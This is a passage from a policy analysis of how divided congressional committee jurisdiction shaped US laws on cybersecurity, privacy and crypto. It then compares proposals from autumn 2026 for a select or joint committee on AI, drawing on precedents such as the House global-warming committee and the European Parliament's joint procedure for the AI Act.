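| Intelligence (both chambers) | Foreign spies were stealing secrets, and companies feared lawsuits if they shared warnings | Legal protection for companies that share information |
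| House Homeland Security | Companies needed a civilian agency they could trust with warnings | Sharing through the Department of Homeland Security |

In 2010 Senate Commerce and Senate Homeland Security each approved its own cybersecurity bill. Their chairs then combined their work, which critics of divided jurisdiction say committees rarely do. Joe Lieberman, the Connecticut independent who chaired Homeland Security, introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 with Susan Collins of Maine, his committee's senior Republican. The chairs of Commerce and Intelligence joined as sponsors.

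The bill would originally have let the Department of Homeland Security require security standards for the most important private systems. John McCain of Arizona, the senior Republican on Armed Services, objected that the bill had skipped a committee markup and that the department was the wrong agency. Senior Republicans on several committees backed a rival bill that focused on sharing information and set no new standards. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed standards too.

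In July the sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered legal protection to companies that adopted them. But the bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed on August 2, when the vote was 52 to 46, and failed again in November. President Obama responded in February 2013 with an executive order, under which NIST wrote a voluntary framework.

McCain's objections support the idea that jurisdiction shapes the remedies legislators favor, since he preferred the agencies his own committee oversaw. Rivalry between committees explains the defeat less well, because three chairs supported the bill and the opposition came mostly from Republicans and business groups who disliked regulation. But the lack of a markup gave opponents a reasonable procedural complaint, which would have been easy to avoid if a single committee had handled the bill.

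### How the 2015 law passed

Three years later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act with much the same committees in place. The biggest change was to the bill, which now left out standards and protected companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they shared signs of an attack with the government or each other. In the Senate, the Intelligence Committee led on the bill and approved it 14 to 1.

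In April 2015, the House passed two competing bills, one from the Intelligence Committee and one from the Homeland Security Committee. It later combined them, which settled the rivalry without making either committee give way first.

A series of intrusions helped the information-sharing bill but did not guarantee its passage. In June 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, where they took background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A week after the first disclosure, Senate Republican leaders tried to add the bill to the defense authorization and fell four votes short. The Senate passed the information-sharing bill in October by 74 to 21, despite objections from privacy advocates. Congressional leaders then put a negotiated version into the year-end spending law that President Obama signed in December.

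A law on reporting cyberattacks followed a similar path. After criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline to close in May 2021, members of Congress tried and failed to add a reporting requirement to that year's defense bill. It became law in March 2022 as part of a spending package, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. It directs owners of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency has written the rules. Justice Department officials objected that the FBI would not receive the reports directly. Sponsors of a federal reporting law for escaped AI agents could face the same objection.

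### The Solarium Commission's committees

In 2018 Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which included four sitting members of Congress, to design a national cyber strategy. In its March 2020 report, the commission recommended a permanent select committee on cybersecurity in the House and a select committee in the Senate, each able to write legislation.

Congress enacted about two dozen of the commission's other recommendations, including a national cyber director in the White House, in the defense authorization that became law in January 2021. Neither chamber created the proposed cybersecurity committee. The director's position took no bills away from any committee, and the Armed Services committees could add it to a bill they already managed. A new committee would have required a change in chamber rules and reduced the jurisdiction of members who could resist it.

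### One chair and the renewal of the 2015 law

The 2015 law shows that a single committee can also cause a deadlock. Congress let it expire at the end of September 2025 and has since revived it through short extensions. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a renewal through 2035, and Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on Senate Homeland Security, introduced two bipartisan bills to do the same. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee, has blocked a long-term renewal.

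According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul says he would support renewal if Congress added his amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies over users' speech. He canceled a 2025 markup that Peters had expected to include the renewal. Peters accused him of confusing the 2015 law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. Paul blames the agency for trying to influence online content moderation under President Biden.

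Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share information about cyberattacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing so far, but he thought the uncertainty had discouraged newcomers. He wanted a new definition to cover distillation attacks, in which a rival copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The deadlock is therefore also delaying a modest AI measure.

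Business groups have tried to bypass Paul by getting a ten-year renewal into the defense authorization (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The latest extension runs only to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take the Senate. No other committee has a strong enough claim to the subject to have given the sponsors a way around him, so overlapping jurisdiction might have helped them here.

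### Data privacy bills from several committees

In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a general online privacy law. Congress has passed laws on children's data, health records and financial records, but no general one.

Committee rivalry was most visible after the data broker ChoicePoint admitted in 2005 that criminals had obtained records on more than 140,000 people. The breach prompted bills requiring companies to notify people whose data was stolen, and by mid-2006 three House committees had each approved one. Energy and Commerce treated a breach as an unfair business practice for the FTC to police. Financial Services focused on banks, which already had privacy duties under a 1999 law, and Judiciary focused on crime and notice to law enforcement. The Senate Commerce and Judiciary committees also approved separate bills, but no bill from either chamber became law.

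The House passed a breach-notification bill from Energy and Commerce by voice vote in December 2009. It would have overridden similar state laws and left enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. The Senate never took it up, although its Judiciary Committee had approved two breach bills the month before. Committee rivalry is a plausible cause of these early failures, because members agreed that people should be notified and disagreed mainly about which agency and which existing law should govern notification.

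### Preemption and private lawsuits

The later privacy bills failed for different reasons. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. The bill would have limited what data companies could collect, overridden most state privacy laws, and let people sue companies after a two-year wait. The committee's Democratic chair and senior Republican sponsored it, and no other House committee had to approve it.

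Both votes against the bill came from California Democrats, whose state had passed its own privacy law in 2018. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, raised the same concern in September and never brought the bill to the floor. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who chaired Commerce, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak and wanted stronger rights to sue.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who by then chaired House Energy and Commerce, agreed on a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. The bill thus had the support of the chairs of the two committees with the strongest claims to the issue. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Senate Commerce, opposed the right to sue. Some Democrats and civil rights groups withdrew their support after the House sponsors removed protections against discrimination. In June House Energy and Commerce canceled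 its markup shortly before it was due to begin, after House Republican leaders objected to the bill.

| Year | Did committees compete? | Dispute over state laws | Dispute over private lawsuits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Yes, three in the House and two in the Senate | Some | Some | No floor vote |
| 2009 | Yes, in the Senate | Some | Little | Passed the House only |
| 2022 | No | Strong | Strong | Approved in committee; no floor vote |
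| 2024 | No; the two lead chairs wrote it together | Strong | Strong | Markup canceled |

Competition between committees had largely disappeared by 2022, but the bills still failed. The dispute over state law had also become harder to settle, because a general privacy law would have taken away rights that Californians already had, whereas a federal breach rule replaced similar state rules. Congress may face the same difficulty with AI as more states pass laws on frontier models.

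A narrower privacy bill, which barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, did pass in 2024. House Energy and Commerce wrote it, the House approved it 414 to 0 in March, and it became law in April as part of a foreign aid package. The same committee, with mostly the same members, abandoned the general privacy bill two months later. Once sponsors described the harm as foreign spying, they did not have to decide whether Americans could sue American companies, and they did not try to replace state privacy law.

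### The 2025 stablecoin law

The Agriculture committees have a say over digital assets because they oversee the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures on oil, interest rates and bitcoin. They have this role because futures trading in the United States grew out of contracts for crops. Senate Banking and House Financial Services oversee the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and other investments. A token that resembles both a commodity and a share in a company can fall under either agency.

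Stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, mostly avoided this problem. Congress treated them as a form of payment and left the main work to Senate Banking and House Financial Services. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of tokens. Smaller issuers may choose state supervision if the state's rules are similar to the federal ones. Congress never reached a compromise like this on preemption in the privacy bills.

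Senate Banking approved the bill 18 to 6 in March 2025. It failed its first test vote on the floor in May, when Democrats who had supported it held out for changes. After more negotiation the Senate passed it 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, and President Trump signed it in July.

The political change in January 2025 probably did the most to break the deadlock. Trump supported the industry, Republicans controlled both chambers, and crypto companies had spent heavily in the 2024 elections. The work was simpler because each chamber had one main committee, but those committees had been discussing stablecoins for several years without producing a law.

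### The market-structure bill

The wider bill determines which agency regulates the rest of the market. In May 2025 the House referred it to the Financial Services and Agriculture committees, and according to the tracking site DeFi Rate, both reported it. The full House passed it in July 2025. The House had passed a similar bill in 2024, but the Senate did not.

The Senate's Banking and Agriculture committees first had to write separate digital asset bills. Agriculture's began as a bipartisan draft in November 2025, but the committee approved a later version 12 to 11 on January 29, 2026, without any Democratic votes (Orrick, *Senate agriculture committee advances digital assets market structure legislation*, 2026).

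The Senate Banking Committee postponed its own markup that month, amid a fight over whether crypto firms could pay customers a return on their stablecoins. Banks feared such payments would draw away deposits. On May 14 the committee approved its bill 15 to 9, with some Democratic support, according to Paul Hastings' *Senate Banking Advances Market Structure*.

Each committee described digital assets in terms of the agency it oversaw. Agriculture's bill dealt with exchanges, brokers and dealers that would register with the CFTC. Banking's bill covered illicit finance, stablecoin returns, software developers, and customers' property when a firm goes bankrupt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Crypto Market Structure Bill* (2026). House tax writers were working on another crypto bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Bill Markup at Banking Panel Hints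 at Potential Tax Moves* (2026).

Even the definition of a digital commodity varied. Paul Hastings' *Recent Updates on Market Structure Legislation* noted that the Senate Agriculture draft based its definition on whether people could transfer a token without an intermediary. The House bill relied mainly on whether the token's value came from the use of its blockchain, the shared transaction record it runs on.

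Republicans released a merged Senate text on July 22, ten weeks after Banking's vote. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) found that it largely kept the core of both committees' bills. The text would require the SEC and the CFTC to write some rules jointly and sign an agreement to avoid supervising the same firm twice. It would also preserve people's existing rights to sue for fraud and let states keep bringing fraud cases, though the CFTC would otherwise have exclusive authority over registered firms.

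The crypto bill's text also contained a section on AI. Six financial regulators would each set up an "innovation lab" where the companies they supervise could test AI products with relief from burdensome rules. Republicans added the labs when they merged the two committees' texts. The relief would apply only to financial firms, while Cruz's SANDBOX Act offers similar relief across the government.

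On September 15, the Senate voted 49 to 50 against ending debate on whether to take up the CLARITY Act, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). Davis-Diver's *The Big Crypto Whiff* (2026) reports that Democrats and a small group of Republicans defeated it despite the crypto industry's unmatched spending in the midterm elections.

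NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that opponents considered the bill too lenient and particularly disliked that it gave most of the authority to the CFTC, which is much smaller than the SEC. Industry executives denied that they were trying to escape scrutiny. Ethics rules were another obstacle. The July text would stop senior officials and their spouses from issuing digital assets for payment, but the ban would end on January 20, 2029, the last day of Trump's term, and only the US attorney general could enforce it.

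The division between committees affected this bill more than it affected the privacy bills. It produced two drafts, two markups and a split between two regulators that PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026) still called politically central in July. But merging the drafts took ten weeks, while the dispute over stablecoin returns had already held up the Banking Committee for four months. Most Democrats rejected the finished bill because of its content.

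The CLARITY Act was still pending in mid-November, when *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, argued that the bill already closed a loophole Democrats had raised. Unless both chambers pass it before January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to start again under Democratic chairs.

### Five technologies compared

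The table also includes atomic energy and gene splicing. It shows the number of committees that approved or held hearings on the main bills, and the time from when Congress began to treat the technology as a problem to the first major law.

| Technology | Committees | Did one lead? | Years to a first major statute | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 joint committee from 1946; 2 before that | Yes | 1 (1945 to 1946) | The atomic bombing of Japan |
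| Biotechnology | At least 4 | No | None since 1975, apart from narrower measures | None; voluntary guidelines and a good safety record reduced the pressure |
| Cybersecurity | At least 6 | Not in 2012; Senate Intelligence in 2015 | 5 (2010 to 2015) | Removal of the standards, major intrusions and a must-pass spending law |
| Data privacy | At least 5 | Not in 2006; Energy and Commerce from 2022 | None since 2000 | None for a general law; fear of foreign spying for a narrow one |
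| Digital assets | 4 | Banking and Financial Services on stablecoins; none on market structure | 12 (2013 to 2025) | The 2024 elections |

The intervals depend heavily on the starting dates. For digital assets, the table counts from the Senate's first hearings on virtual currency, in November 2013. Counting from bitcoin's launch in 2009 would make the interval 16 years, and counting from the first broad Senate bill in 2022 would make it 3. Cybersecurity would look even quicker if the definition included the 1980s law that made hacking a federal crime.

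Congress passed the 2015 cybersecurity law with at least six committees involved, so divided jurisdiction does not make legislation impossible. The 2024 privacy draft failed even though the two lead chairs had written it together, so agreement between committees is not enough to pass a bill. But five cases are too few to estimate how much an extra committee reduces a bill's chances.

With only five cases and many possible explanations, a factor can match the outcomes by chance. Suppose that each case either produced a major law or did not, and that an irrelevant factor has a 50 percent chance of matching the outcome in any one case. That factor would match all five outcomes about 3 percent of the time. If someone tried four unrelated factors, such as party control, industry support, a crisis and the number of committees, the chance that at least one matched all five would be about 12 percent.

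The choice of technologies is also a problem. They are well known partly because Congress fought over them, and subjects that a single committee settled quietly would rarely come to mind. Nuclear power is the only one that a single committee controlled for decades, and it was also a government monopoly that began in wartime secrecy. Its one-year wait for a statute is therefore weak evidence of what an AI committee could do.

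Comparing bills on the same technology is more reliable, because the committees stayed nearly the same while the bills changed. In cybersecurity, privacy and digital assets, Congress passed a narrow measure after a broad one had failed or while one was failing. A fairer test of the committees' effect would cover every technology on which Congress held hearings over several decades, record how many committees received the main bills, and compare bills of similar breadth.

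## Select committees, task forces and joint committees as remedies

Five Democratic senators called for a new congressional committee on AI in the fall of 2026. None of them proposed to merge or abolish an existing committee. Their plans differ mainly in whether the new panel would write bills itself or investigate and advise the committees that do.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

After Jacob Coxon's warning about the AI industry in September, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Senate's two party leaders to ask for a bipartisan select committee from the start of the next Congress. According to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, the panel would have subpoena power and leaders from both parties. It would hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on jobs, children, privacy, elections and critical infrastructure.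 It would also produce legislative recommendations, which suggests that Commerce, Judiciary and the other committees would still receive and mark up the bills.

The main gain from a select committee would be subpoena power. Hawley could not compel Sam Altman to attend his September hearing, but the chair of a select committee probably could. If the committee's two leaders had to agree on every subpoena, as shared leadership might imply, either could protect a witness by refusing.

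On September 29, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also called for a bipartisan Senate select committee. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) describes it as a panel to coordinate AI policy. Coordination would be useful if several bills moved at once, since senators have already proposed giving the testing of advanced models to different departments. But the panel could only point out conflicts between bills unless the Senate let it amend or delay other committees' bills.

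John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea on November 19 in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked them to "consider" a select committee with enough power and resources to help the Senate keep pace with AI. The committee would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" and keep constant attention on the subject. Hickenlooper did not specify whether it could issue subpoenas or write bills. He also wanted it to show voters that Democrats could be trusted on AI, an aim that fits poorly with the bipartisan panel Gallego and Luján had in mind.

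Van Hollen replied with a proposal for a bipartisan joint committee that would develop legislation while existing committees oversaw the AI industry (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). This nearly reverses Gallego's plan, in which the new panel would investigate and existing committees would legislate. Van Hollen's reason was that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. His plan leaves open who would hold the markup, since "developing" a bill could still mean handing a draft to the Commerce Committee.

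Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee on AI safety modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). If she also wants it to have that committee's powers, hers is the only plan that would take bills away from existing committees.

| Proposal | What the panel could do | Could it write bills? | What existing committees would keep |
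|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego: Senate select committee | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, recommend laws | Apparently not | Markups and oversight of their agencies |
| Luján: Senate select committee | Coordinate AI policy | Not specified | Probably most of their current work |
| Hickenlooper: Senate select committee | Draw attention to AI and support other committees | Not specified | Their current work |
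| Van Hollen: joint committee | Hear experts and develop bipartisan legislation | It could draft them; markup power not specified | Oversight of the AI industry |
| Slotkin: committee of both chambers | Oversee AI safety | Yes, if it followed the atomic energy model fully | Much less on AI safety; other AI subjects |

Similar ideas have come from outside the Senate. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Politico report that House Democrats were preparing a select committee with subpoena power in case they won the chamber, which they then did. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), argues for a joint committee focused on one danger, the automation of AI research.

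### Votes, chairs and the leadership race

The House can create a select committee by majority vote, so in January Democrats could do it without Republican votes. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster the necessary resolution, so Democrats, with 56 seats, would need at least four Republican votes. Both chambers must agree to create a joint committee, and one created by statute, as the atomic energy committee was, would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

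Chairs of existing committees have the most to lose from a new one. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted a House committee on global warming, and John Dingell, who again chaired Energy and Commerce, objected strongly. Pelosi got her committee, but without the power to write bills. An incoming chair in 2027 could reasonably make a similar objection to an AI panel. Standing committees already have staff, agency contacts and draft bills, and a new panel might hold hearings on the same events while the real negotiations happened elsewhere.

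The evidence is weaker for another possible objection, that setting up a committee wastes time. The House voted to create its select committee on China on January 10, 2023, and the committee held its first hearing seven weeks later. A delay of that length would matter little compared with the months that bills have spent waiting for markups.

Schumer responded to the proposals by relying on the existing committees. His spokesperson told Giella that he had been working for months with incoming Democratic chairs on an AI agenda and intended to pass comprehensive legislation. The statement did not mention a new committee. On December 1, the Democratic caucus chose Schumer over Van Hollen in a secret ballot, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

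The vote left the joint committee's sponsor without control of the Senate schedule, but it was not a judgment on the joint committee itself. Much of the contest was about whether the party needed a new leader after Schumer's decade in the post, and some senators were negotiating over their own committee assignments. Two days later Schumer named his leadership team (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). The posts, such as whip and chair of outreach, are party jobs that give their holders no jurisdiction over bills.

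Van Hollen had also proposed changing Senate procedures so that companies could not stall legislation indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). That remedy addresses delay on the Senate floor, which a new committee would not change.

### The House committee on global warming

The House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, which Pelosi and Dingell fought over, is the best-studied precedent for a select committee that can only investigate. It existed from 2007 until Republicans took control of the House in 2011, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, chaired it throughout.

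Lewallen (2018), in *Congressional Attention and Opportunity Structures*, compared the select committee's hearings with those of other committees in the two Congresses from 2007 to 2010. The select committee had no power to write legislation, but it held more hearings than any other committee on climate change and alternative energy. It also held the most on energy and environmental policy generally, although several standing committees had long-established claims to those subjects. It called different witnesses from the other committees, which widened the range of sources informing the debate.

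Some of the difference in the number of hearings was nearly inevitable, because a committee that marks up no bills and authorizes no agencies has more time to hold them. Markey was also an unusually committed chair, and his party had just regained the House. An AI committee with a less committed chair might do less. The finding about witnesses is probably more useful for AI. A panel with no jurisdiction over an agency or industry might call fewer officials and companies than the standing committees do, and more researchers who test models for dangerous behavior.

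The select committee's effect on law is harder to judge. In June 2009 the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Energy and Commerce wrote the bill, and Markey was one of its two main authors because he also chaired a subcommittee there. His work on the select committee may well have helped him, but he needed his seat on Energy and Commerce to turn it into a bill. If Congress creates an AI panel without bill-writing power, its members' other committee assignments could matter as much as the panel's own remit.

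### The Senate working group and the House task force

Congress has already tried less formal bodies for AI. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, formed the Senate AI Working Group with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They held nine private forums with executives, researchers and advocates that fall. In their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the senators wrote that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee" and that they wanted to complement the committees' work.

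The Senate AI Working Group's roadmap passed most of the hard questions back to the committees. According to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, it made few explicit calls for guardrails and recommended that committees examine how existing rules applied to AI. It also called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, but only the Appropriations Committee could recommend that money. The working group could only encourage that committee to keep assessing what AI needed.

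The roadmap's introduction mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios", but its recommendations barely addressed them. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that a handful of lawmakers planned to press the issue because the roadmap had largely sidestepped it. One of them, Utah Republican Mitt Romney, later co-sponsored the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the bills of the Senate Homeland Security committee. The bill would require developers to evaluate and guard against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. In this case, members of the standing committees took frontier risk more seriously than the body created to look at AI as a whole.

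The privacy of the forums was another weakness. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg run an AI policy center that supported Schumer's effort in June 2023 but objected to the off-the-record meetings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they call the decision to meet off the record a consequential mistake. Senators may have spoken more frankly in private, but the public could not see which arguments had persuaded them, and there were no transcripts to compare with what the same senators later put in bills.

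The working group's specific proposals had mixed results. The CREATE AI Act would give researchers access to computing power and data through a national resource. Three of the group's four senators backed it and the Commerce Committee approved it, but it expired with that Congress and its sponsors had to reintroduce it, according to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Senator Heinrich's office. The bill was far less divisive than mandatory testing, yet support from most of the group was not enough to get it through the Senate.

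The House set up its own task force in February 2024, with 24 members divided equally between the parties. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu chaired it. Its report that December contained 89 recommendations. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists the report's principles, which include to take an incremental approach and to "affirm the use of a sectoral regulatory structure", meaning that each agency should deal with AI in its own field. Since committees oversee agencies, that principle also supports leaving jurisdiction over AI divided among committees.

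The research recommendations were similarly cautious. The task force wanted Congress to keep monitoring AI's effects on industry and to support basic research at universities, according to *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) from CRA, an association of computing researchers. By September 2026 Speaker Johnson considered much of this work obsolete.

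The task force had more effect through its members than through its report. Obernolte later introduced the FRONTIER Act and Lieu the AI Kill Switch Act, which both go well beyond the report's incremental approach. Lieu also joined a House Democratic commission on AI and told the Miami Herald that it would give Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026. Both men knew a good deal about computing before 2024, so not all of this can be credited to the task force. But a temporary panel can train legislators who later write bills in other committees, an effect that a count of enacted recommendations would miss.

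### The House committee on China

The House select committee on competition with China can investigate but cannot report bills. Its official name presents the Chinese Communist Party as a strategic competitor of the United States. Sixteen members attended its hearing on AI on June 25, 2025, and the transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

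A hearing with that title encourages members to treat delay as the main danger, though other dangers still came up. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the ranking member at the time, used the hearing to announce that he was working on a bill to make artificial general intelligence safe. But the rivalry with China was still the reason for the hearing, and a member who thought American companies were themselves the problem had to argue against its premise.

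The committee's members can still sponsor legislation as individuals. That week the chair, John Moolenaar of Michigan, and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill to keep federal agencies from using AI made in China and other adversary countries. House Oversight has jurisdiction over federal purchasing, so the select committee could publicize the bill but not vote on it.

An AI committee's remit could have a similar effect. Gallego's list of subjects is broad enough to cover loss of control, jobs and competition with China, so the chair would choose what to emphasize. A committee formed around automated AI research, as the Center for American Progress suggests, would start with loss of control and might neglect fraud or copyright. If the founding resolution tasked the panel with keeping America ahead in AI, its hearings would probably sound much like the China committee's.

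### The European Parliament's joint procedure

The European Parliament also had to settle jurisdiction over a single large bill, and did so without creating a new committee. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Parliament's internal market committee, which handles product rules, was the natural choice to lead because the proposal regulated AI systems much as the EU regulates machinery and toys. The civil liberties committee also claimed the bill because it covered police use of facial recognition and other threats to basic rights, and several other committees wanted a share.

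The dispute lasted until December 2021, almost eight months after the proposal. The leaders of the Parliament's political groups then put the two committees jointly in charge and gave the legal affairs, industry and culture committees a lesser role. Under the Parliament's rules for joint work, the lead committees appoint negotiators who write one draft report, and neither committee can produce a rival text. The committees debate the draft in joint meetings with both chairs presiding, and their members vote together.

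Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, led for the internal market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for the civil liberties committee. Members proposed more than 3,000 amendments. The two committees approved the amended text on May 11, 2023, by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and the full Parliament approved it in June by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The joint procedure took 17 months to reach a committee vote.

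The law the EU adopted in 2024 kept both frames. Its structure comes from product regulation. Makers of high-risk systems must assess them against set requirements before sale, and national authorities police the market. The civil liberties frame appears in bans on social scoring and on scraping facial images to build databases, and in a requirement that public bodies and some companies assess how a high-risk system might affect people's rights. The Parliament had voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but national governments obtained exceptions for police uses such as searching for kidnapping victims.

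The procedure was only partly responsible. The Commission's proposal already contained both product rules and some bans, so one committee working alone would have started from a mixed text. The Parliament's position added civil liberties protections, which is some evidence that the second committee mattered. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models mostly fell outside both committees' traditional subjects. Legislators added these rules after ChatGPT's release, and they now impose extra testing and incident-reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

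From 2020 to 2022, Tudorache chaired the European Parliament's temporary special committee on AI, which could investigate and make recommendations but could not amend legislation. He then helped write the AI Act for a standing committee, much as Markey had moved between his two posts in Washington.

Congress would find the European method harder to copy because the Parliament had one text to assign, while members of Congress write their own bills. Sponsors who disliked the joint draft could introduce another bill and seek a different referral. The House does have a comparable tool, since the Speaker may, with the House's approval, send a bill to a temporary committee of members from the committees that claim jurisdiction over it.

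The House used this method for President Carter's energy plan in 1977. Standing committees worked on their parts under a deadline, a 40-member temporary committee assembled the package, and the House passed it in August, less than four months after Carter presented it. The Senate then split the plan into several bills, and Congress took until the fall of 1978 to pass a weaker version. A single AI package from the House might also be split up and weakened, particularly if it overrode state laws.

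### Attention, expertise, drafting and enforcement

The remedies address different problems. In the table, enforcement means checking that companies and agencies comply once rules exist, which includes getting information they would rather not share.

| Remedy | Attention | Expertise | Drafting | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select committee that only investigates | Strong | Moderate, through its own staff and new witnesses | Weak; other committees receive the bills | Moderate, with subpoena power |
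| Select or joint committee with power over bills | Strong | Strong if members stay for years | Strong, though floor votes remain a problem | Strong if agencies must report to it |
| Working group or task force | Brief | Moderate; members take it elsewhere | Weak | None |
| Joint work by existing committees on one bill | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Weak once the bill passes |
| Revived Office of Technology Assessment | Weak | Strong | Indirect | Indirect |

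Attention is probably the least scarce of the four now. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A select committee like Markey's would have drawn more additional attention to AI in 2023 than it would in 2027, although it could sustain that attention if news coverage declined.

The need for expertise is a better argument for a new body, but Congress could also get expertise without creating a committee. Van Hollen also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress closed the office by cutting off its funding but never repealed the law that set it up, so an appropriation would be enough to reopen it. Its reports could serve every committee that works on AI without a fight over jurisdiction.

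A panel that can only recommend adds a step to drafting before the bill reaches the committees that must approve it. Joint work between committees would help more if Commerce wanted testing rules and Judiciary wanted liability rules, because members could bargain over both in one text. Joint work would not have saved the Cruz–Klobuchar draft, which stalled within one committee.

A committee with real powers is better suited to overseeing enforcement. A temporary panel may disappear before an agency has finished writing its rules, and the two European Parliament committees that handled the AI Act had to set up a separate joint group to monitor how it was working. Subpoenas help only when a chair knows what to ask for, so even a strong panel would need companies to report on the models they use internally.
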